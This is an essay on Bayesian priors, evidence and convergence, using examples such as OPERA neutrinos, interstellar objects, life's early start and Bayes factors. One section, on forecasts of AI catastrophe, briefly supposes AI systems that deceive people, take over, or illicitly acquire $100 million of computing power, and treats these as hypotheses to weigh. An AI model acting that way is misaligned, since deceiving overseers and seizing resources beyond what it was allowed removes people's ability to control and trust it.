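The same reasoning can lead people to reject the truth, as Jaynes acknowledged. Educated people in Laplace's youth dismissed stories of stones falling from the sky, until a shower of meteorites at L'Aigle in 1803 left fragments that French scientists could examine. Jaynes met similar disbelief when he and a colleague found a way of analysing signals that was many times more precise than the usual one. They won people over by giving away their computer programs, so that doubters could try the method on their own data.

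### Neutrinos that seemed faster than light

In September 2011, the team running OPERA, a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, reported that neutrinos sent from the CERN laboratory near Geneva, 730 kilometres away, had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The errors the team knew about had around a one in a billion chance of producing a discrepancy that large.

That number didn't account for errors the team didn't know about. Suppose there was a 1 in 100 chance that such a complicated timing system had a hidden fault that could produce the result. The report could then multiply the odds of faster-than-light neutrinos by at most about 100. Those odds started very low because a century of experiments supported relativity. There was also some direct evidence against the result. Neutrinos from a star that exploded about 168,000 light years away reached the Earth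 in 1987 within hours of its light. At the speed OPERA measured, they would have arrived about four years before the light. But they had much less energy than the neutrinos from CERN, so they might have behaved differently.

Most physicists expected someone to find a mistake, and the team asked others to help look for one. In the autumn it repeated the measurement with much shorter pulses of neutrinos and got almost the same answer. This ruled out an error in how the team had matched arrivals to the long pulses, but the new test relied on the same timing equipment. Early in 2012 the team found a badly connected optical fibre that had delayed a timing signal by about 73 nanoseconds, and a clock that ran slightly fast and had partly offset this error. Measurements with another detector in the same laboratory then showed that the neutrinos travelled at the speed of light, to within measurement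 error.

### Coincidences picked after the fact

People can also overstate how strong evidence is by choosing which features count as evidence after seeing them. Suppose an object has 100 independent features, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of being odd. There is a 63% chance that at least one is odd and an 8% chance that at least three are. But someone who picks out three odd features and multiplies their probabilities gets one in a million. *On coincidences and Bayesian reasoning, as applied to the origins of COVID-19* recommends asking instead how likely we were to see anything at least as surprising as what we saw.

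A recent example is 3I/ATLAS, discovered in July 2025, the third interstellar object astronomers had seen passing through the solar system. In *Is Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS Alien Tech?* (2025), the Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb and two colleagues, Adam Hibberd and Adam Crowl, considered whether it might be alien technology. They put the chance that its path would lie within five degrees of the plane of the Earth's orbit at 0.2%, and the chance that it would approach Venus, Mars and Jupiter as it did at 0.005%. Multiplied together, these come to 1 in 10 million. The three said they did not necessarily believe the hypothesis.

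Socas (2025), in *3I/ATLAS. A cat on my balcony*, parodies this kind of argument by applying it to himself. He is taller than 99% of people, has two uncommon conditions that affect about 3% and 4%, and lives on a small island, as about 1% do. By the same arithmetic, he writes, the probability that he is human is 0.00001%, so he must be an alien in disguise. The calculation is an example of the prosecutor's fallacy, which came up in the Sally Clark case.

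The first coincidence is real, but the 0.2% figure understates how likely it was. That figure covers only objects that go round the Sun in the opposite direction to the planets, as 3I/ATLAS does. An object going the same way as the planets would have seemed just as suspicious, so 0.4% is a fairer figure. Socas thinks a spacecraft would have had good reason to go the same way, since that would make the planets easier to approach.

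The second coincidence isn't independent of the first. Socas points out that any object crossing the inner solar system in the plane of the planets will probably pass fairly close to some of them. He also doubts that the approach to Venus was close, since the Earth comes within less than half that distance of it. He accepts only the approach to Jupiter as a genuine coincidence. Loeb also argued that the object might have been avoiding the Earth, because it would be on the far side of the Sun from us when it came closest to the Sun. But a close approach to the Earth would surely have been taken as evidence of a spacecraft too.

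The paper did suggest that a spacecraft might fire its engines near the Sun to stay in the solar system, which observers could check. The object passed closest to the Sun on 29 October 2025 and didn't brake. By then telescopes had detected water vapour and carbon dioxide coming off it, as we would expect from a comet. Astronomers have given it a comet's designation, and by late 2026 it had passed Jupiter and was on its way out of the solar system.

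### The case for a higher prior

Socas's main objection concerns the prior. If he hears a meow on his balcony at night, he assumes it's a cat and not an alien imitating one, because cats are common. The solar system alone has thrown between a trillion and hundreds of trillions of comets and asteroids into interstellar space, and it has produced no kilometre-sized spacecraft. If other stars are similar, nearly every interstellar object that reaches us should be natural.

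Some people think this makes the prior too low. Lane (2025), in *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, argues that alien visitors to Earth are not highly improbable, so the evidence for them need not be extraordinary. He cites estimates that around 3 million technological civilisations could have arisen in our galaxy, and he finds no good evidence of an obstacle that would have stopped nearly all of them. Many would be much older than ours and could have had plenty of time to reach us.

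But the prior probability that a passing object is a spacecraft depends on how many spacecraft there are compared with comets. If 3 million civilisations had each launched a million large craft, and each of the galaxy's 200 billion stars had expelled a trillion comets, comets would outnumber craft by about 70 billion to 1. A defender of the spacecraft hypothesis can fairly reply that craft might head for planets like ours, while comets arrive by accident, so the ratio among visitors could be much less extreme, though nobody knows by how much.

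Loeb had made a stronger claim about 'Oumuamua, the first interstellar object, which astronomers spotted in October 2017. It had an extreme shape and sped up slightly as it moved away from the Sun, although telescopes saw no escaping gas that could have pushed it. Loeb put the probability of a natural explanation at about one in a trillion, and suggested that the object was a thin sail pushed by sunlight. Cowie, in *The 'Oumuamua Controversy*, replies that even so, a natural explanation can still be the best one if the prior for an alien object is small enough. Loeb needs a prior that isn't negligible, and according to Cowie he gets it mainly from optimism about how much alien life there is.

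Cowie thinks such optimism is unjustified. Published estimates of the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy range from 0.0003 to 100 million, so he argues that we can't be confident there are many. That is true, but Loeb doesn't need to be confident. Someone who gives a 10% chance to a galaxy full of spacecraft could easily have a prior for alien technology far above one in a trillion.

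Loeb's figure of one in a trillion is the weaker part of his argument because it leaves almost no room for a natural cause that nobody has thought of. If there is even a 1 in 100 chance that some such cause would produce an object like 'Oumuamua, its strange behaviour can't multiply the odds of alien technology by more than 100. In 2023 Jennifer Bergner and Darryl Seligman proposed that hydrogen trapped in 'Oumuamua's ice had escaped as sunlight warmed it, giving the object a small push. Telescopes lost sight of 'Oumuamua in January 2018, so nobody can test either explanation on the object itself.

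## Does the prior stop mattering as evidence accumulates?

Bayesians who allow people to start from different priors say that evidence will bring their opinions together. They usually have in mind cases like a coin, which we can toss as often as we like, rather than cases like 'Oumuamua, which we can't observe again.

Suppose three people want to know how often a certain coin lands heads, and it comes up heads in 70% of their tosses. We can describe each person's prior as a set of imaginary tosses. The first person has a uniform prior, which is equivalent to one head and one tail. The second is nearly sure that the coin is fair and might have a prior equivalent to 50 heads and 50 tails. The third expects mostly tails and might have a prior equivalent to one head and nine tails. Each person's probability that the next toss will be heads is the share of heads among their real and imaginary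 tosses combined.

| Prior | Before any tosses | After 10 tosses | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 67% | 69.6% | 70.0% |
| Nearly sure the coin is fair | 50% | 52% | 60% | 68.2% |
| Expects mostly tails | 10% | 40% | 64.5% | 69.4% |

The widest gap shrinks from 40 points to less than 2. The person who expected tails started furthest from 70% but moved faster than the one who was nearly sure the coin was fair, because the first person's prior was worth only ten tosses and the second's was worth a hundred. Nuclear TALENT's *When do priors matter?*, from a physics training programme, gives similar results. If the true rate of heads is 40%, most priors lead to similar estimates after about 200 tosses, but if it is 90%, a prior strongly concentrated on other values takes much longer to reach a similar estimate.

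As evidence accumulates, two people's probabilities can converge while the ratio between their odds stays the same. Pruss (2012), in *Priors don't wash out*, imagines two people who give the same hypothesis prior probabilities of 10% and 90% and agree on every likelihood. Their odds differ by a factor of 81, and each piece of evidence multiplies both odds by the same amount, so that factor never changes. When the first person reaches 99%, the second is at 99.99%. One commenter correctly objected that the difference between the two probabilities still shrinks toward zero. Which comparison matters depends on the decision. If the hypothesis is that a dam is sound, the first person sees a 1 in 100 chance of failure and the second about 1 in 8,000, and they might well disagree about whether to evacuate the valley.

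### What the theorems promise

In 1963 Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage described a check to make once the data are in, which they called the principle of stable estimation. If the data leave only a narrow range of values with any real likelihood, and the prior is nearly flat across that range and not enormously higher somewhere else, then the posterior is close to what a uniform prior would give, so nobody has to work out their exact prior.

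The thousand tosses narrow the coin's rate of heads to roughly 65% to 75%. The person who expected tails has a prior about 15 times as high at 65% as at 75%, and their final estimate differs from the uniform prior's by 0.6 percentage points. The person who was nearly sure the coin was fair has a prior about 13,000 times as high at 65% as at 75%, and their estimate differs by 1.8 points.

*The frequentist theory of Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn, 2022) sets out the Bernstein–von Mises theorem for smooth models with a fixed number of unknown quantities. As the data grow without limit, the posterior approaches a bell curve whose centre and width depend on the data and not on the prior. A Bayesian's 95% range then nearly matches the interval a statistician would report without using a prior. For this to happen, the true value must be among those the model allows, the prior must be positive and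 smooth around it, and different values must predict different data.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if two people see the same evidence and assign probability zero to exactly the same events, each must be certain that their predictions about the future will become arbitrarily close. The proof assumes countable additivity, the disputed rule that the probabilities of an infinite list of exclusive possibilities add up to the probability that one of them is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the two people's certainty that they will agree doesn't guarantee that they will.

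We can't tell from any of these results how soon the prior will stop mattering. The first applies only after the data have arrived, and the other two describe a limit. However many tosses we plan, someone could have a prior that outweighs them. A person whose prior was worth a million tosses, half of them heads, would still put the chance of heads on the next toss at 50.02% after our thousand.

### When more evidence doesn't help

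A prior of exactly zero never changes. Suppose a coin keeps landing heads. Someone who gave a one in a billion chance to its having two heads, and otherwise thought it fair, will think the two possibilities about equally likely after 30 tosses. Someone who gave two heads no chance will still think the coin is fair after 30 million.

A whole range can have a prior of zero too. Suppose someone is certain that no coin lands heads more than 60% of the time. If the true rate is 70%, their estimate will approach 60%, and further tosses will make them surer of a rate just below that. Someone with a uniform prior will approach 70%, so the gap between the two estimates will approach ten points and never close. Both people have consistent opinions, but one rules out what the other allows, so the Blackwell–Dubins theorem doesn't apply. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart have proved that the same endless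 stream of evidence can permanently polarise people who differ in this way.

When there are only a few hypotheses, the remedy is to give each one a little probability. This is much harder when a model has infinitely many unknowns. Kleijn notes that the general convergence results typically leave a set of exceptions with a total prior probability of zero, and the truth could be one of them.

In 1986, the statisticians Diaconis and Freedman published an example in which a scientist repeatedly measures a quantity with an instrument whose errors are as likely to be too high as too low. The pattern of errors is otherwise unknown and could be any symmetrical curve, so describing it takes infinitely many numbers. Diaconis and Freedman used a standard kind of prior for unknown patterns and showed that, for some true patterns, the estimates swing between two wrong values however many measurements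 the scientist makes.

Andrew Barron, commenting on their work, argued that the prior was a poor choice. Under this kind of prior, some readings are certain to recur exactly, which never happens when errors follow a smooth pattern, so it gives the real data a far lower probability than even a crude smooth pattern would. His complaint is reasonable, but the scientist might not notice the problem from the estimates, since each looks quite precise.

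Evidence also can't distinguish between hypotheses that give it the same probability. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time, and one person is 90% sure that the coin is weighted, while another is 90% sure that the tosser has a trick. Both explanations give heads the same probability on every toss, so the likelihood ratio is always 1. After a million tosses the two people will agree on the 70% but disagree about its cause exactly as much as before. They could probably settle the question quickly by having someone else toss the coin.

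### The early start of life on Earth

Life appeared on Earth fairly soon after the planet had oceans, and many people have taken this as a sign that life starts easily. This evidence is hard to interpret, because we couldn't have found ourselves on a planet where life never started.

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that the mere existence of life on Earth has the same probability whether life starts easily or hardly ever. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) describes a challenge by Whitmire, who treats life on Earth as old evidence, like the orbit of Mercury in 1915. On this view, we should ask how probable life was before it began, when Earth was one lifeless planet among many. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) uses this approach to calculate a Bayes factor above 10 for the hypothesis that life starts quickly compared with how long planets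 stay habitable. If life typically took ten times as long to start as planets stay habitable, a planet picked in advance would have only about a 10% chance of developing life.

But nobody picked Earth in advance. Astronomers would have seen the shift in Mercury's orbit whether or not Einstein was right, whereas nobody could have seen a lifeless Earth. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) find in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* that our existence is evidence only against chances of life so low that there would probably be no observers anywhere. With a million habitable planets, that means a chance well under one in a million per planet.

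The date at which life started might tell us more. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, assumed that life starts at random, at an unknown average rate λ per billion years. Let a be the time it took for life to appear after Earth became habitable, and b the latest it could have appeared and still left time for people to evolve. Given that we are here, the probability of a start as early as Earth's is

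(1 − e^(−λa)) / (1 − e^(−λb))

If λ is very high, this probability is close to 1. If λ is very low, it is close to a/b, because a rare event that has to happen within a period is equally likely to happen at any point in it. The early start can therefore favour a high rate over a very low one by a factor of at most about b/a. In Spiegel and Turner's optimistic case, a is 0.2 billion years and b is 3 billion, so the limit is 15. In a conservative case, where intelligence needs at least 3.1 billion years to evolve, a is 0.8 billion years and b is 0.9 billion, so the limit is 1.1.

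They tried three diffuse priors on the optimistic case, with rates from 0.001 to 1,000 per billion years. The table gives the probability that life would take more than a billion years on average to start.

| What the prior spreads probability evenly over | Before the evidence | After |
|---|---|---|
| The rate | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Each tenfold step in the rate | 50% | about 12% |
| The average waiting time | 99.9% | 99.4% |

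The evidence barely changes the probabilities in the top and bottom rows. Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis had earlier found that life is probably common, but Spiegel and Turner traced that finding to a hidden prior much like the one in the top row. They prefer the prior in the middle row, which lets the evidence have some effect. But the result depends on the lowest rate that prior allows. If the lowest rate is one start of life in the whole observable universe, the 12% becomes roughly 40%.

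Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, tried to get round this. He treated the time that intelligence takes to evolve as unknown, and compared two extremes, that life typically starts much faster than it did here or typically takes far longer. With only the extremes to compare, there is no need to average over the rates between them, so people with different priors over those rates get the same Bayes factor. When the first sign of life is early enough, the Bayes factor in favour of a fast start is at least

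T / (2t)

where t is the time from the first oceans, 4.4 billion years ago, to the earliest sign of life, and T is the whole period in which Earth can support beings like us. Kipping puts T at 5.3 billion years, since plants should die out about 0.9 billion years from now.

| Earliest evidence of life | Billions of years ago | Bayes factor for a fast start, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Microfossils in Australia | 3.5 | 2.8 |
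| Layered fossils in Greenland | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Carbon in zircon crystals | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| Last common ancestor of all living things | 4.2 | 13 |

The last row comes from Kipping's *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025). Abiogenesis is the start of life from non-living matter. The paper uses the same model as in 2020 but a new date, because in 2024 biologists comparing genes estimated that the last common ancestor of all living things lived about 4.2 billion years ago. That date raises the Bayes factor above 10, the usual threshold for strong evidence, and its uncertainty allows values from about 10 to 18. Kipping acknowledges that the date may be wrong and that conditions like Earth's may be rare.

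Kipping also varied how long Earth will stay habitable and when the first civilisation could have arisen, and the Bayes factor stayed at 10 or above. The Bayes factor is more sensitive to the number of improbable steps. The 2 in the formula stands for two slow events, the start of life and the arrival of intelligence, which must both fit into the same period. If evolving intelligence took three improbable steps in a row, the 2 becomes a 4, and the Bayes factor falls from 13 to 6.5. Life would then have had to start early for us to be here, so its early start would be less surprising even if life almost never begins.

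Spiegel and Turner's optimistic case had already allowed a Bayes factor of 15, so the two analyses disagree less about the strength of the evidence than their conclusions suggest. A Bayes factor of 13 raises the probability of a fast start to 93% for someone who began at 50%, but only to 1.3% for someone who began at 1 in 1,000. Kipping removed the prior over rates, but the probability of a fast start still depends on the prior odds between fast and slow.

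Researchers have also used different formulas for the likelihood, and Brewer and colleagues show that these are compatible. Some count our existence and the present date as background knowledge, which belongs in the prior, while others count them as evidence. With any of these formulas, the likelihood is nearly flat across a huge span of low rates. If there are a million habitable planets, it is almost the same for a rate of one start per hundred billion years as for one per hundred trillion, so within that span a person's posterior has the same shape as their prior.

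A second origin of life would be much better evidence because, as Spiegel and Turner point out, we had to find ourselves on a planet with life, but our existence doesn't require life on a neighboring planet. The probability of life starting independently on Mars during half a billion habitable years would be about 1 in 2,000 at a rate of one start per trillion years, and close to 1 at a very high rate.

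### Certain of success in advance

The philosopher Gordon Belot (2013) argues that the theorems meant to reassure Bayesians about their priors force Bayesians to be certain in advance that they will find the truth, even about problems where failure is easy to imagine. He calls this "orgulity", an old word for pride.

For example, suppose a machine produces a sequence of heads and tails, and someone wants to know whether the heads will ever stop for good. This person gives a 50% probability that the machine will toss a fair coin for ever, and divides the other 50% among all the points at which heads might stop. After any head, a long enough run of tails will make the person 99% sure that heads have stopped. Now suppose the machine produces tails until the person is 99% sure, then produces a head, and repeats this for ever. The person's opinion will keep swinging back and forth, yet at the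 start the person gave all such sequences together a probability of zero.

Belot shows that any Bayesian would fail on infinitely many sequences. He also shows that if a Bayesian is open-minded, meaning that more data could always change their mind, the sequences on which they fail are "typical". This is a term from topology, where a set of sequences can be defined as large without using probabilities.

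One reply is that topological size is a poor guide to what will happen. In a topologically typical sequence of tosses, the share of heads never settles down, yet a fair coin has zero probability of producing such a sequence. This reply seems right, but it uses a probability to dismiss those sequences, and Belot objects to being so sure of one's probabilities.

Adam Elga replied that Bayesians can give up countable additivity, and then they need not be certain of converging to the truth. But without that rule, a person can become more and more certain of something false and be unable to distinguish this from learning the truth. *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2022) argues that Belot's worries mostly disappear if we read the theorems as claims about a large but finite number of observations. A person can then expect, without being certain, to be close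 to the truth after enough observations.

*Pride and Probability* finds that the answer depends on the problem. For several natural kinds of question, the sequences on which a Bayesian succeeds are typical, but every sufficiently complex class of questions includes some for which they aren't. In *Objectivity and Bias*, Belot criticizes other theories of knowledge over such problems too, so giving up Bayesianism wouldn't necessarily help.

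The objection matters most when someone uses the convergence theorems to defend a prior, because the probability that evidence will correct a bad prior is itself calculated from that prior. Someone who assigns the truth zero probability will therefore be just as certain of finding it as someone who doesn't.

### Forecasts of unprecedented catastrophe

Some people think that forecasts of human extinction from AI are in the same position as the two opinions about the weighted coin. They call a probability "canonical" if every reasonable scientific approach would give roughly the same number from the available evidence. They consider the chance of a large asteroid impact canonical because everyone keeps correcting their estimates using routine observations of orbits. They don't consider the chance of a catastrophe from AI canonical, because different accounts of how AI will develop fit the record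 so far equally well.

The argument's two examples of such accounts are the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of building superintelligent AI to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison of it to an approaching asteroid. Both accounts predict another year without a disaster, so the likelihood ratio stays near 1. Other news can push the two sides in opposite directions. If a new AI system finds many security flaws in software, one side may see a dangerous ability and the other a way to repair the flaws. The gap between them would then widen and narrow over time instead of closing.

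They also cannot settle the matter by starting from the simpler account, because each account has its own basic concepts. A future that is easy to describe with one set of concepts may be complicated with the other, much as the length of a program depends on the programming language.

One objector imagines aliens whose planet has never been hit by a meteor. If they see an object the size of the Moon heading straight for them, they can work out from physics what will happen. The objector thinks the same is true of AI, since we already know a great deal about algorithms, economics and politics. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is mostly argue from models of these subjects, and other evidence can test those models. So an ideal reasoner with enough patience could settle the question from what we know today.

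The argument's defender answers that the aliens agree about how meteors work and need only measure this meteor, whereas the dispute about AI is over which mechanism is at work. More data will help only if its probability differs between the rival accounts. If "AI systems will deceive us and take over" and "our institutions will keep them in check" predict everything seen so far equally well, the posterior odds equal the prior odds, even for a reasoner with unlimited computing power.

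That follows from Bayes' theorem, but only if the accounts predict the record equally well, and small differences compound. If one account made each new observation only 1.2 times as probable as the other did, 25 independent observations would multiply the odds by about 95. Years without a disaster are also evidence. Ten of them would multiply the odds of an account with a 5% yearly chance of disaster, relative to one with a 0.1% chance, by about 0.6. They are almost no evidence against an account on which the danger begins only once AI passes some level of ability that it hasn't yet reached.

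Some forecasts about AI have also been tested against what happened, such as the tournament's forecasts of the speed of progress. The argument is much stronger for the last step, whether a very capable AI would turn on us, than for the whole chain of events.

Its defender suggests that rivals look for an event they both expect to come before any catastrophe, such as an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million worth of computing power, and agree beforehand on how it should change their opinions. If both accept that the event would be five times as probable on one account as on the other, seeing it should multiply each rival's odds in favor of the first account by five, whatever their priors.

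## Can evidence be weighed without a prior?

Scientists who cannot agree on priors can often agree on a likelihood ratio. Likelihoodists think that scientists should report that ratio and leave the priors out. The British statistician A. W. F. Edwards defended this view in 1972, and the American statistician Richard Royall did so in 1997. The philosopher Elliott Sober recommends this approach wherever no frequency can supply a prior.

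Likelihoodists hold that evidence favours hypothesis A over hypothesis B if it is more probable given A than given B, and that the likelihood ratio measures how strongly. They call this the law of likelihood. By a common convention, a ratio of 8 or more counts as strong evidence.

Royall distinguished what the evidence supports from what to believe and what to do. Tokhadze (2022), in *Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief*, describes a patient, Eve, who tests positive for a skin disease. The test is positive for 95% of people with the disease and 5% of people without it, so the result favours disease by 19 to 1. If only 1 person in 10,000 has the disease, the probability that Eve has it is still about 0.2%. Her doctor might reasonably treat her anyway if the medicine is harmless.

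### What to believe

Most scientists want to know whether a theory is true, and they can't learn that from a likelihood ratio alone. The philosopher Greg Gandenberger argues in *Why I Am Not a Likelihoodist* that there is no good way to get from likelihood ratios to beliefs or actions without priors.

No fixed factor is large enough that we can safely believe A over B whenever the evidence favours A by that much. Tokhadze describes a machine that holds ten numbered tickets and selects 0, 4, 6 and 8. This selection had a probability of 1 in 1,024 if each ticket had an even chance of being selected, and 1 if the machine was bound to select exactly those four. The evidence therefore favours the second hypothesis by 1,024 to 1, but whatever the machine selected, some hypothesis of that kind would have fitted perfectly. With more tickets, the factor can be as large as we like.

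Royall faced a similar objection involving a card draw. Drawing the ace of diamonds from a shuffled deck is 52 times as probable if every card is the ace of diamonds as it is if the deck is ordinary. He accepted that the draw is strong evidence for the trick deck over the ordinary one, but said we may still disbelieve in the trick deck because we thought it so improbable beforehand. His answer is consistent, but it uses a prior to decide what to believe.

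Tokhadze replies to Gandenberger that the threshold can vary from case to case. If it is a little above 1,024 for the machine, one selection isn't enough, but a second identical selection is, because the ratio is then over a million. The choice of threshold looks very much like a prior, though. Someone who gave the random hypothesis the same probability as all 1,024 fixed selections together would need a ratio of more than 1,024 before favouring any one of them.

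Tokhadze accepts that something has to play the role of a prior, and argues that the ratio of two priors can do so without a value for either. Two theories may be about equally simple and successful even if nobody can say how probable each one is. His example is a brain-scan study. Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but object to pushing someone off a bridge to stop it. In 2001 Joshua Greene and colleagues found more activity in brain regions associated with emotion when people considered the pushing case. That result is more probable if emotion explains the different answers than if people are applying a single moral rule to both cases. If the two explanations started out about equally plausible, emotion is now the more probable one, though a third explanation might be better than either.

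This method avoids putting a number on unknown explanations, which cancel out as they did for the food inspector's two kinds of kitchen. But the ratio of the priors is still a prior, and rivals often disagree about it most. Tokhadze concedes that the method may not help with questions such as whether God designed the physical constants to allow life.

### Composite hypotheses

The law of likelihood works when both hypotheses give the evidence a definite probability, as "fair" and "heads 80% of the time" did for the coin that landed heads eight times in ten. "The coin is biased" didn't, and neither do most scientific hypotheses. "The drug works" covers every size of effect, and "something other than life made this gas" covers processes that nobody has thought of. Kipping's survey of planets was such a weak test because he allowed those processes to be arbitrarily common.

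According to a review of his 2008 book *Evidence and Evolution*, Sober agrees that composite hypotheses have no objective likelihood, and recommends comparing them with methods such as the Akaike information criterion. This method divides the likelihood of each hypothesis's best-fitting version by about 2.7 for every quantity adjusted to fit the data. For the coin, the likelihood ratio in favour of bias falls from 6.9 to 2.5. The method needs no prior, but it estimates which hypothesis would better predict new data, not which is true.

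Bayesians instead use a prior to average over the possibilities. After a thousand tosses, that prior hardly affected anyone's estimate of the coin's rate of heads, but it can still greatly change a Bayes factor.

### The Jeffreys–Lindley result

Suppose researchers test the null hypothesis that a drug's average effect is exactly zero by measuring its effect on n patients. They use units in which individual results have a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 1. Let z be the average result multiplied by √n, which is the number of standard errors between that average and zero. The usual significance test turns z into a p-value, the probability of a result at least that far from zero if the null hypothesis is true. A z of 1.96 gives a p-value of 0.05 for any number of patients.

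To calculate a Bayes factor, we also have to say how large the effect might be if there is one. A common choice is a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation τ, the width of the prior. The Bayes factor in favour of the null hypothesis is then

√(1 + nτ²) × exp(−(z²/2) × nτ²/(1 + nτ²))

The table keeps z at 1.96 and the width at 1, and changes only the number of patients.

| Patients | Average result | p-value | Bayes factor for the null hypothesis |
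|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.196 | 0.05 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.0196 | 0.05 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00196 | 0.05 | 146 |

With a million patients and an average result of 0.002, the significance test rejects the null hypothesis at the usual threshold, while the Bayes factor strongly supports the null. Under the prior for a drug that works, the effect is likely to be somewhere around 1 in size and very unlikely to be so close to zero. Under the null hypothesis, the average would typically fall within about 0.001 of zero, so a result of 0.002 is unlikely, but still much more likely than if the drug works.

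Jeffreys described this behaviour in 1939, and the statistician Dennis Lindley made it famous in 1957. According to *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013), it happens for almost any prior over the effect, and it led many commentators to conclude that one of the two approaches must be wrong. But the two calculations needn't agree, because the p-value concerns only the null hypothesis, while the Bayes factor compares that hypothesis with a particular rival.

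The result requires a lump of prior probability on zero or, as *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) notes, on a sufficiently narrow interval around zero. Such a prior makes sense for a particle that may not exist, but less for a drug, since nearly every drug probably has at least a slight effect.

*Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) shows that the Bayes factor does not depend on the sample size if the prior is completely indifferent to the sample size. Such a prior must give every doubling of the effect the same probability, so someone has to choose the smallest and largest effects to allow, as with Jeffreys' prior for the cubes.

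### The same data, opposite conclusions

Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox*, shows that the conflict can arise between two Bayesians, even with ordinary sample sizes. Suppose 50 observations have an average of 0.28, which gives z = 2.0 and a p-value of 0.046. An analyst whose prior has a width of 0.8 gets a Bayes factor of 0.83 for the null hypothesis, which slightly favours an effect, while one whose prior has a width of 1.5 gets 1.47, which slightly favours no effect. The favoured hypothesis changes at a width of 0.99. A default prior in widely used software, which has a slightly different shape, gives a Bayes factor of almost exactly 1.

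If there is an effect, the two analysts nearly agree on its size, with estimates of 0.274 and 0.280. The data are enough to determine the size, but they can't offset the probability that the wider prior gives to large effects that didn't occur.

A reversal between 0.83 and 1.47 isn't very alarming, because both numbers mean that the data barely distinguish the hypotheses. Starting from even odds, the null hypothesis has a probability of 45% for one analyst and 60% for the other. With 50 observations and z = 3, a prior would need a width of almost 13 to reverse the result, and few people would expect a drug to have an effect 13 times as large as the usual variation between patients. Large samples are more troubling. Lovric also considers a clinical trial with 5,000 patients and z = 1.96, where the average result is only 0.028.

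| Width of the prior | Bayes factor for the null hypothesis |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.62 |
| 0.707 | 7.3 |
| 1 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 20.7 |

The Bayes factor changes 33-fold, from weak evidence for an effect to strong evidence against one. Lovric concludes that Bayes factors are less objective than some advocates claim, since everyone who calculates the p-value gets the same number.

Many Bayesians would reply that the analysts are testing different hypotheses. *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios* (Bartoš, Marsman and colleagues, 2026) treats the prior as part of the hypothesis, so a different prior should give a different answer. "The effect is probably around 0.05" predicted the trial better than "no effect", and "the effect is probably around 2" predicted it much worse. This defends the arithmetic well but is little use to a reader who sees only that the Bayes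 factor was 20.7 against an effect. Bartoš and colleagues therefore recommend calculating the Bayes factor over a range of priors. For a complicated model, this can mean running an analysis that takes hours or days once for each prior, but they found a way to recover the whole curve from one additional analysis.

Astronomers studying the atmospheres of planets around other stars have the same problem because they often have little basis for their priors. Thorngren, Sing and Mukherjee (2025), in *Bayesian Model Comparison and Significance*, generated data with an upward slope and compared a model with a slope to one without. Widening their priors from a width of 2 to 1,000 cut the Bayes factor for a slope from 2,465 to 9.9, although the fitted curves were almost identical. From even odds, the probability that there was no slope rose from 0.04% to about 9%. They also warn that narrower priors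 make the program finish faster, which may tempt researchers to narrow them and so raise the score of a model with extra gases.

### The most that the data could show

If nobody can agree on a prior over the size of an effect, we can calculate the Bayes factor for the prior that makes the strongest case against the null hypothesis. This is called the minimum Bayes factor because it is the smallest possible factor for the null. With Lovric's formula, the minimum is z × exp(−(z² − 1)/2), which occurs when nτ² equals z² − 1. If we allow a prior of any shape, the minimum is exp(−z²/2), which occurs when the prior puts all its probability on the observed effect.

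In 2001, Thomas Sellke and colleagues published an upper limit on the Bayes factor against the null hypothesis. For a broad class of rival hypotheses, the limit is −1/(e × p × ln p), where p is the p-value. The table gives the largest Bayes factor in favour of an effect under each approach.

| z | p-value | Bell-curve prior centred on zero | Sellke's formula | Any prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.046 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
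| 2.5 | 0.012 | 5.5 | 6.8 | 23 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 18 | 23 | 90 |
| 5 | 0.0000006 | 33,000 | 45,000 | 270,000 |

A result with a p-value of 0.046 can't multiply the odds of an effect by more than 7.4, and for most reasonable priors the factor is under 3. Someone who started at even odds should still give the null hypothesis at least a 12% chance, far more than the 4.6% that people often infer from the p-value. The minimum Bayes factor can show that evidence is weak but not that it is strong, because the actual Bayes factor may be much closer to 1 or even favour the null hypothesis.

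Thorngren and colleagues found that nearly every paper on exoplanet atmospheres that used Bayes factors had misused Sellke's formula. Astronomers put their Bayes factors into it and worked backwards to a p-value, which they reported in "sigmas", the equivalent of z. A Bayes factor of 23 became "3 sigma", which sounds like a 3 in 1,000 chance of error, but if the two models started at even odds, a factor of 23 leaves a 4% probability that the simpler one is right. The 3 in 1,000 for dimethyl sulphide on K2-18b came from this conversion. The error didn't affect conclusions about the strongest signals, such as carbon dioxide on the planet WASP-39 b.

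### What a sceptic would have to believe

Reverse Bayes starts from a conclusion and works out which prior would lead to it. I. J. Good, a British statistician, suggested this in 1950, and Robert Matthews later developed a version for medical trials.

In the earlier example of 50 observations with z = 2, the data raise the odds of an effect by a factor of at most 7.4, whatever the prior on its size. Bringing the probability of the null hypothesis below 5% therefore requires starting odds of at least 2.6 to 1 in favour of an effect, a probability of 72%. Anyone who started lower should still give the null hypothesis a probability above 5%.

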